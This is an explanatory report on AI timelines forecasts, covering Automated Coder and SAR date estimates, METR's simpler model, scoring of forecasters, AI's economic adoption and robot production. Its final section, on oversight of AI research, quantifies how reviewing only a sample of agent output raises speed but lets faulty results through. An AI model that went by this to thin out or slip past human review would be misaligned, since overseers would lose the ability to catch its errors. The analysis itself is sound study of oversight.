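The model's first date depends on how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The original version estimated this from METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo at first required an 80 percent horizon of three years of work, then lowered it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. The lower threshold takes 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, which moves the date about six months earlier at the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo was using. In August 2026 the group added two other methods. One uses revenue, which at the leading developer has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses how much annual revenue a company would have when it first had an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year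 in September, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). If it grew sixfold a year, in the middle of the range the group uses, it would reach a threshold of $1 trillion in the spring of 2028. A threshold of $2 trillion would add almost five months. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

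The group gives most weight to the other new method, coding uplift. An uplift of 1x means that AI adds nothing, so the calculation tracks uplift minus one and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady pace. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

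log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift is now 1.5x | 5.25 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift is now 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
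| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 7 months | 4.25 | 30 | February 2029 |
| An Automated Coder needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| An Automated Coder needs 100x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

The threshold matters less here than it does for time horizons, which is an advantage of the method. Even a fivefold error in the threshold moves the forecast date by only a year. The weak point is the doubling time, because the predicted wait is proportional to it.

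Kokotajlo's doubling time comes largely from two surveys at Anthropic. In September 2025, some of the heaviest users of its coding agent reported a median uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5. By April 2026, staff using Mythos Preview reported an average of 4x. Uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3 in about seven months, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

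If staff consistently exaggerate, for example by always reporting twice the true gain, the estimated doubling time stays the same. But the two surveys covered different people and used different kinds of average, and the first survey's answer was so close to 1x that a small error matters. If the true figure in that survey had been 1.5x, there would have been 2.6 doublings instead of 3.6.

Exaggeration does affect the starting level. In October 2026, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported a 12x coding uplift. If that figure were accurate, less than one doubling would remain, and Kokotajlo's formula would give an Automated Coder by about February 2027. METR's doubts about the 12x figure apply to that date too.

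For the forecasts published in August, each author weighted the three methods and then adjusted the result by judgment. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, earlier than the simple calculation, partly because the full model shortens the doubling time as agents take over more coding. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029. Lifland's was January 2030, which included extra time for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Past experience supports adding some extra time. When *AI 2027* came out, the group's model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, while Lifland's own forecast was 2030. Lifland now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

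### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, was too complicated and too sensitive to one poorly understood parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". This parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and Kwa found that changing it alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. No measurement comes close to determining its value. The uplift method, which the AI Futures Project adopted six months later, partly addresses this objection because it depends much less on this kind of curvature in the trend.

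Kwa's alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight parameters and two main equations:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is human labour, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β again sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

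The first equation is the growth equation from the last section with one addition. As AI takes over tasks, people move to the remaining ones, so the labour on each of those rises by a factor of 1/(1−f), where f is the fraction of tasks automated. That factor is 2 when half of the tasks are automated and 100 when 99 percent are. AI never automates every task in this model, so people are always the bottleneck.

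A hand calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 AI could do 25 to 50 percent of the tasks, and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. Going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. With a multiplier of 17, near the geometric middle of that range, and a starting share of 37.5 percent, reaching 99 percent takes a two-millionfold increase in effective compute. At 13-fold a year, that happens in autumn 2031.

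Kwa's simulations assume that compute grows more slowly after 2029 and that automation speeds up software progress. Their median date is 2032. In the hand calculation, the date moves from the end of 2028 to 2034 between the low and high ends of the range for automation speed. Better data on how many real tasks each new model automates would therefore narrow this forecast more than further work on the equations.

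Several of the assumptions are deliberately cautious. Kwa rules out full automation, assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, and leaves out superhuman research taste. In most simulations, research output still reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

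That is a strong conclusion for a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up. Kwa took the parameter values from other timelines models and from asking around, and says the model probably can't be tested on past data because AI automated very little research before 2025. The model more convincingly supports the narrower claim that a forecaster can reject both complete automation and superhuman taste and still predict transformative AI in the 2030s.

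### The November revision

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect SAR to arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030.

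METR's investigation at Anthropic was the largest single reason. Its central estimates imply that AI is multiplying the company's pace of progress by about 1.7. The group then dated SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
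| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the share of tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date, February 2027, has the least support. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7x speedup by November. The February 2027 median therefore comes from a small and unusual subset of the model's runs, and the model had just made a bad prediction. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x is slower than the growth in most of the runs they had kept.

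The 1.7x figure is uncertain, and METR's lower estimate, which includes other developers' models, would reduce it to about 1.3x. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Those inputs include staff, chips for experiments, and the training compute that METR discounts as a cause.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters more for forecasting than the current speed does, but outsiders cannot verify it because Anthropic redacted the details.

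Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not all as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra's view that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". It adds that even people who worry about such systems mostly expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

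### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate coding by early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but it was not their median. The scenario gives the AI Futures Project an unusually specific record against which to check its forecasts.

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, published alongside the scenario, estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. Its contributors disagreed widely. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote it, expected the milestone to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

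The group first moved its dates later. In January 2026 it was forecasting autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said many others had also pushed their dates back over the previous year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was.

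Within three months the group had reversed direction and moved its dates earlier. In April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons, and coding agents had become a commercial success. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The dates moved earlier again in August and November.

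A forecaster who fully uses the evidence shouldn't be able to guess which way the next revision will go, because any foreseeable change belongs in today's forecast. Three moves in a row towards earlier dates suggest that the group was reacting too slowly in 2026. thezvi makes the same complaint about November's revisions in general, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their acceleration for months. But three moves are a small sample, and the large move before them went the other way. A safer conclusion is that these medians can shift by two years on a few months of data, so the ranges deserve more attention.

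The group also compares actual progress with the scenario's predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The group converts this pace into dates by dividing the scenario's timings by it. In the scenario, takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, new data had raised the measured pace to about 75 percent, which gives August 2027 to December 2028. In August, the group put the pace at 70 to 90 percent.

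These averages combine very different results. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a critic of the February grade pointed out that uplift was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted, and that the overall 65 percent came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Revenue was at 80 percent of the predicted level. The *AI 2027* side replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, well below Anthropic's $65 billion.

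The critic was right to single out uplift, AI's effect on the pace of research, because the scenario's dates depend on it and data centres can be on schedule even if AI isn't speeding up research. But in November Lifland and colleagues judged that uplift was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that jump from far behind to ahead must be real, but some of it reflects a switch from guesses and surveys to METR's estimate, and nobody can say how much.

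### Surveys, panels and other forecasters

Most other forecasters have predicted slower AI progress than occurred. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the LEAP forecasting panel in August 2025 and later scored its predictions along with others. His own forecasts on the two benchmarks below were more optimistic than most of the panel's.

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
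|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, made the least accurate forecasts of AI progress, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd found that company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

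The largest miss came from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In December 2024, their median date for AI to solve a mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted such results, in July 2025. Sceptics' forecasts should also be checked against results, and they did badly on mathematics. Gary Marcus, who had also dismissed *AI 2027* as a work of fiction, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

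Specialists who update their forecasts often have also underestimated AI progress. Cotra's January forecast of the time horizon looked too low within weeks. Cotra also predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. According to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that prediction later seemed to have been wrong, but a closer look made this less clear.

These misses are good evidence that forecasters underrated progress on problems with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about when AI will run a research programme. Most of the scored questions concern benchmarks or revenue. Forecasters did well on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

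The same split appears within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports having expected the 50 percent time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, when it was about 20 times as long. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, it was only a half to a third as long as on METR's. Naam's much larger 33-fold gap uses an 80 percent standard. Someone who looked only at the easily checked tasks would expect the Automated Coder far sooner than someone who looked at ordinary company work.

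AI companies have set dates of their own, which can soon be checked. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Before November's evidence appeared, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged that unlikely. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims by March 2028 to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment. Company targets are partly plans and partly advertising, so they carry less weight than forecasts from people with no commercial stake. Still, by Todd's scoring, ignoring such targets would have been a mistake.

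### When one person chooses every input

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs first and then had a computer calculate the dates, which rules out deliberate tuning but doesn't make the three results independent.

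Someone who already expects an Automated Coder around 2028 will tend to find a one-year time horizon, a 20x uplift and a matching level of revenue all plausible without calculating anything. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing values for it. The three methods also use the same projections of chips, staff and algorithms. Each method sets the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, and the projections turn that requirement into a date, so an error in them would shift all three dates in the same direction.

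Correlated errors can greatly reduce the benefit of averaging estimates. If three estimates have equally large and unrelated errors, averaging them cuts the typical error by 42 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it by only 7 percent. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but the results suggest that it is high. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland had the same model and the same three methods available, yet their medians were more than two years apart. The choice of forecaster evidently matters a lot, perhaps more than the choice of method.

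November's agreement is similarly weak because most of the methods draw on benchmark scores, staff surveys or automation figures from one company, Anthropic. The METR report that prompted the revision also relied on Anthropic's records. Kwa's separate model gives a later date, but it borrows some of its inputs from the AI Futures Model.

Agreement between forecasts would be stronger evidence if the forecasters had chosen their inputs separately and used data from different companies. OpenAI's task records are the best candidate so far for such independent data, though they show fast improvement at 50 percent reliability but not at 80. The 2027 dates therefore rest on less evidence than the number of methods suggests, although they could still be right.

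### Current forecasts

The ranges for the three August forecasts run from the date by which arrival has a 10 percent chance to the date by which it has a 90 percent chance. All three predate METR's report on Anthropic, and the forecasters have since moved their dates for SAR earlier.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Range | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | During 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on method | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
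| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Differs by author | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% chance in 2027 | Surprising if nothing close exists by the end of 2028 | Nobody slows development |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
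| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 | Same |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 | Same |
| OpenAI | AI researcher that advances deep learning and alignment | By March 2028 | None given | A company target |
| METR (Kwa), February 2026 | AI can do 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 | Most simulations by the early to mid-2030s | Compute growth slows after 2029; no deliberate slowdown |
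| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | Median of 2116 when asked about all occupations | Predates reasoning models |

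## From automated research to a transformed economy

A company that automates its AI research still has to sell the results to hospitals, builders and law firms that work much as they did the year before. Some forecasters expect customers, regulators and physical machinery to determine how fast the wider economy changes. Others expect capable AI to do much of the work needed for its own adoption.

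### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case for a slow change. By "normal" it means comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took a long time. The paper separates three processes that forecasts often merge. Invention produces new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as coding agents. Adoption happens when people and organisations decide to use the products. Each process has its own speed limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

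The slowest part comes after a firm has started using the product. Narayanan (2026) called this stage adaptation in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, and illustrated it with factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one but kept the old layout, which didn't work well. It took 40 years to learn that electric power could go wherever a machine was needed, so the whole factory could be laid out around the assembly line. That also required new ways of training and hiring people, and new labour laws. Narayanan thinks adaptation to AI has hardly begun, even in software.

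A better model doesn't remove these obstacles, because most of them lie outside the model. A new medical treatment may need 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of patients, however quickly AI designs it. Some rules forbid productive uses of today's systems. Institutions can also fail to change even when everyone sees the benefit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology.

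Customers may also be cautious for good reason. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points. A firm can hand over the tasks at which an agent always succeeds, but if the agent might fail at any task, somebody has to check all its work.

Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, which also included deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If coding took no time, an engineer would therefore be about 1.5 times as productive, and cheaper software could increase demand for engineers. Radiology gives reason for caution about forecasts of job losses. A decade ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but there are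 now more of them.

According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the essay also makes the bolder claim that each round of AI progress has to wait until the previous round is in wide use, because models need experience of real work. The case for slow adoption doesn't depend on this claim. The claim looks weak after 2026, because capabilities rose quickly while most American firms, by the government's count, were not using AI at all. But the gains were largest where a computer can check the answer, so the claim may still hold for work that can only be learned through practice.

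### What the authors say about 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if models improve rapidly, so they hold that a breakthrough in capability shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. By that standard, the fact that OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in September is no evidence against it. This position is consistent, but it means that their view can be tested only by what happens outside the laboratory.

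Their position on self-improving AI has shifted. In 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it, and that their argument would hold even if it arrived. By July 2026 Narayanan considered it achievable in the lab, and said the framework was correct unless a discontinuity, possibly from self-improvement, made future effects unlike past ones. Narayanan still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In Narayanan's view, self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are separate achievements, and none guarantees another. Narayanan also argued that today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades with no further improvement, because firms would gradually clear the obstacles.

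The keynote also described language models as seemingly nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. Within two months, that judgment looked wrong for mathematics. It has held up better for research questions without a checkable answer, such as the two open-ended ones that Kirgis and colleagues gave to agents.

### When a tenth of the work stays human

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, AI can help 90 with their tasks, while the other 10 do work that stays human, such as nursing or approving a building. Every product needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If AI makes the first kind ten times as productive, a unit of output that used to need 1 unit of labour now needs 0.9 ÷ 10 + 0.1 = 0.19 units. Once workers have moved to where they are needed, output is 1 ÷ 0.19, or about 5.3, times as high.

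| Productivity of the AI-assisted tasks | Labour per unit of output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 0.19 | 5.3x |
| 100x | 0.109 | 9.2x |
| 1,000x | 0.1009 | 9.9x |
| Unlimited (the tasks are free) | 0.1 | 10x |

Going from 100x to 1,000x raises output by less than 10%. By then, nearly all spending goes to the tasks humans still do, because everything else costs almost nothing.

The table also assumes that 90 people can change jobs immediately. When the automated tasks are free, output depends only on how many people do the remaining ones, however much AI improves. If training and hiring can expand that group by 5 percent a year, the economy grows at the same rate and takes 47 years to reach the tenfold ceiling. At 20 percent a year, it takes 13 years.

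Assuming that human and AI services must be used in fixed proportions gives the lowest ceiling on output. If people can partly replace scarce human services with cheap AI ones, at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, free AI multiplies output tenfold before anyone changes jobs and a hundredfold afterwards. The ceiling also doubles if AI learns to do half of the remaining tasks. Even a tenfold rise would transform the economy, so a small human share is a much better reason to expect the transformation to be slow than to expect it to be small.

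### The case for speed

People who expect a fast change think the comparison with electricity fails because AI at the level of top experts could do much of the work of redesigning a workplace and teaching its staff, which an electric motor could not. AI can also be copied, so a firm with one capable AI accountant would need only enough chips to run a thousand of them, rather than having to find a thousand people with years of training. New companies could organise themselves around AI workers from the start and take customers from firms that were still reorganising. Some also dispute that adoption has been slow so far. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* called the spread of AI "extraordinarily fast".

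They also have an answer for physical work. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, many of whom are far less productive than the best in their trade. In the second, AI-run robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. In the third, nanotechnology, machines assemble structures atom by atom. The third stage is highly speculative. The first requires no new machines and would help with the retraining that slows growth in the example above.

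Self-driving cars show that deployment can take years after the software works. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* points out that Waymo basically has the technology, but that most taxis won't be driverless for years because the company still has to obtain vehicles and permission. Copying the driving software costs almost nothing, but it doesn't supply either of these. Even if AI could prepare a flawless application for every city overnight, officials and voters would still have to trust the technology.

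In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens criticises Narayanan and Kapoor on the grounds that AI may change what it means to be human, but thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

### Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI tried to put the fast case into an economic model that users can adjust. *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, has three parts. The first projects AI development from computing power, the second determines which work the resulting AI can automate, and the third is a growth model in which research raises productivity but ideas get harder to find. The model also determines investment, with adjustment costs that penalise expanding it too quickly.

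Investment and automation form a loop. Investment pays for computing power, which developers use to train more capable AI and to run it. That AI automates more tasks, output rises, and the economy can afford more investment. AI research has a similar loop, but this one runs through the whole economy, so it depends on customers and factories as well as better software.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth surged more easily than expected in the GATE model, and that the model justified much larger investments in AI. The paper also describes wide disagreement about AI's effect on growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 percent to American output over ten years, while others consider growth above 30 percent a year plausible. Ten years at 30 percent would make the world economy almost 14 times as large.

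The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* highlighted the model's most startling forecast, world growth of 23 percent in 2027 under the default settings. World output usually grows by about 3 percent a year, and the figures for late 2026 show no sign of such an acceleration, so that date is almost certainly wrong. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch, called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial but valued having something precise to argue about. Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to how the model treats those costs. A hospital's unwillingness to change its procedures is much harder to quantify than the cost of building data centres too quickly.

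### How quickly factories could build robots

Robots are easier to forecast because they are made from parts that suppliers already count. Manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière's Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). Production had been doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, so the trend is a poor guide to demand for useful ones.

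If a robot appeared that could do most manual work, and money were no obstacle, a new factory to build it would take six to nine months in China at best. It would usually take two years or more in the West, although carmakers there could convert an existing plant in six to ten months. Robot makers would then run short of reducers, the gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for force. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year even if robot makers bought every one. Reducers don't need the clean rooms that chips do, and Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold.

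They judge that if that demand arrived at the end of 2027, producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

That number is small compared with a world workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. Epoch AI finds that robots typically work 3 to 10 times more slowly than people but could work 20 hours a day. Each robot would then do 2 to 6.7 hours of human work a day, and 10 million of them would match 2.5 to 8 million people on eight-hour shifts, or less than a quarter of one percent of the workforce. Later robots should be faster. Today's robots struggle most with new objects and places, and most demonstrations avoid the problem by using a robot trained for one setting.

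Price is unlikely to stop humanoid robots from spreading. A humanoid costs about $100,000 today, and Todd assumes in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that costs fall by 20 percent each time production doubles. Increasing production from 10,000 a year to 10 million takes ten doublings, which would bring the cost down to about $11,000.

Floor space alone makes it hard to believe that factories would be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, as a commenter on Todd's article guessed. Humanoid plants should produce roughly as many units per square foot as car plants, and the world makes around 90 million vehicles a year. Converting every car plant would yield perhaps 80 million robots a year, so a billion would need more than 12 times the space of the whole car industry, or a radically different kind of factory. Denain and Rivière's forecast leaves out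 superintelligent managers and robots that build robots, omissions that could make it far too low for the 2030s. But people and existing machines would have to build the first large wave of robots.

### What the figures show so far

Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Benaich explains in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that the estimates measure different things. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (*The Tribune*, 2026) reports another survey, of people who had been through a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses.

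| Source | What counts as use | Share of businesses |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | The firm reports using AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp, a payments company | The firm paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| McKinsey | Someone at the organisation reports regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| Goldman Sachs programme alumni | The owner reports using AI | 86% |

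The Census figure is the best guide to the whole economy, because Ramp counts businesses in its own transaction data and more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Census share is 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so the Census data can't be used to measure a long-run trend.

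Many firms would try AI under either view, so these counts do not distinguish between the two. Depth of use is more informative, and it currently supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Only 15 percent of the small businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations. A Gallup poll from the third quarter of 2026 found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily.

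Profits have barely moved. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that Apollo's chief economist found flat margins and flat real revenue per worker outside the seven largest technology firms. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent together with the stock market boom, and called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Narayanan and Kapoor expected this, as did most forecasters with short timelines, who place the transformation after AI has automated research. These results therefore count against GATE's default settings more than against the fast view in general.

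Employment data are even harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, alongside 319,000 extra construction jobs linked to data centres. The two figures cover different periods, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI also varies widely from month to month, with 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. An OECD survey of 13 countries, reported in Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026), has the advantage of a comparison group. Over a year, 11 percent of firms that used AI reduced their staff, compared with 12 percent of firms that didn't.

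Even that result may not last. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by Goldman's Joseph Briggs that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Some trades already show what such a change could look like, such as American call centres, where employment is 39 percent below its earlier trend.

The best evidence for the fast view is AI companies' revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about sevenfold between the start of 2026 and September, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. Customers don't usually increase their spending that fast on something they find useless, but their spending doesn't show that they produce more. The combined revenue is also only about 0.1 percent of world output, too little to settle an argument about the whole economy.

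Even if the two companies' revenue only tripled each year, it would pass $1 trillion in the second half of 2028 and $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of today's world output, about two years later. For the transition to take decades, growth would have to slow sharply well before then, as firms ran out of uses that didn't require reorganising.

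## What human oversight does to the pace, and whether it can keep up

An agent's work affects the next AI model only after somebody decides to use it. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Agents do very little of the high-level planning. Checking and approving work slows research, but it is also how the company finds out whether the research is sound.

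*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. Its term "oversight gap" means the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. A gap can open even at a company with enough staff and tools, because managers may skip checks to save time or money.

### How review limits speed

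A simplified example shows how much time checking can take. Suppose an agent attempts a job first, at no cost in human time, and succeeds with probability p. A person then reviews the result, which takes a fraction f of the time the job would have taken by hand, and redoes the job if the agent failed. The average human time per job is f + (1 − p), so

speedup = 1 / (f + 1 − p)

Suppose review takes a tenth of the original time. An agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time, as OpenAI's did in October on tasks of two to four hours, gives a speedup of about 1.6x. At 90 percent the speedup is 5x. Even an agent that never fails gives only 10x, because someone still has to review everything. If review takes up a fraction of the original time as large as the agent's success rate, the agent saves no time.

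Some kinds of work take more effort to review than others. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects in which scientists used agents to update old research programs. One team rebuilt a program that matches fragments of genetic material to their place in a genome, then ran the old and new versions on 10,000 fragments. The two versions agreed more than 99.8 percent of the time. This check took little effort because the team could use the old program's results as the right answers.

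A new training method can't be checked against known answers, so the reviewer may have to read the code, look for flaws in the experiment and repeat it at a larger scale. TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can still need substantial correction, so a quick look isn't enough. If review takes 30 percent of the original time, an agent with a 90 percent success rate gives a speedup of 2.5x instead of 5x.

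Kokotajlo's calculation in August assumed that an Automated Coder would give a 20x uplift, which in this example means cutting human time to 5 percent of the original. No agent can do that while people spend 10 percent of the original time reviewing every result, so either review has to get faster or people have to check less.

### The temptation to check less

If a company reviews only a random sample of results and uses the rest unchecked, human time falls in proportion to the share reviewed, but so does the number of failures anyone notices. The table assumes that reviewing a result takes a tenth of the original time and always reveals any failure. It shows faulty results as a percentage of all results.

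| Share of results reviewed | Speedup at 46% success | Faulty results used | Speedup at 90% success | Faulty results used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.6x | None | 5x | None |
| Half | 3.1x | 27% | 10x | 5% |
| One in ten | 16x | 49% | 50x | 9% |

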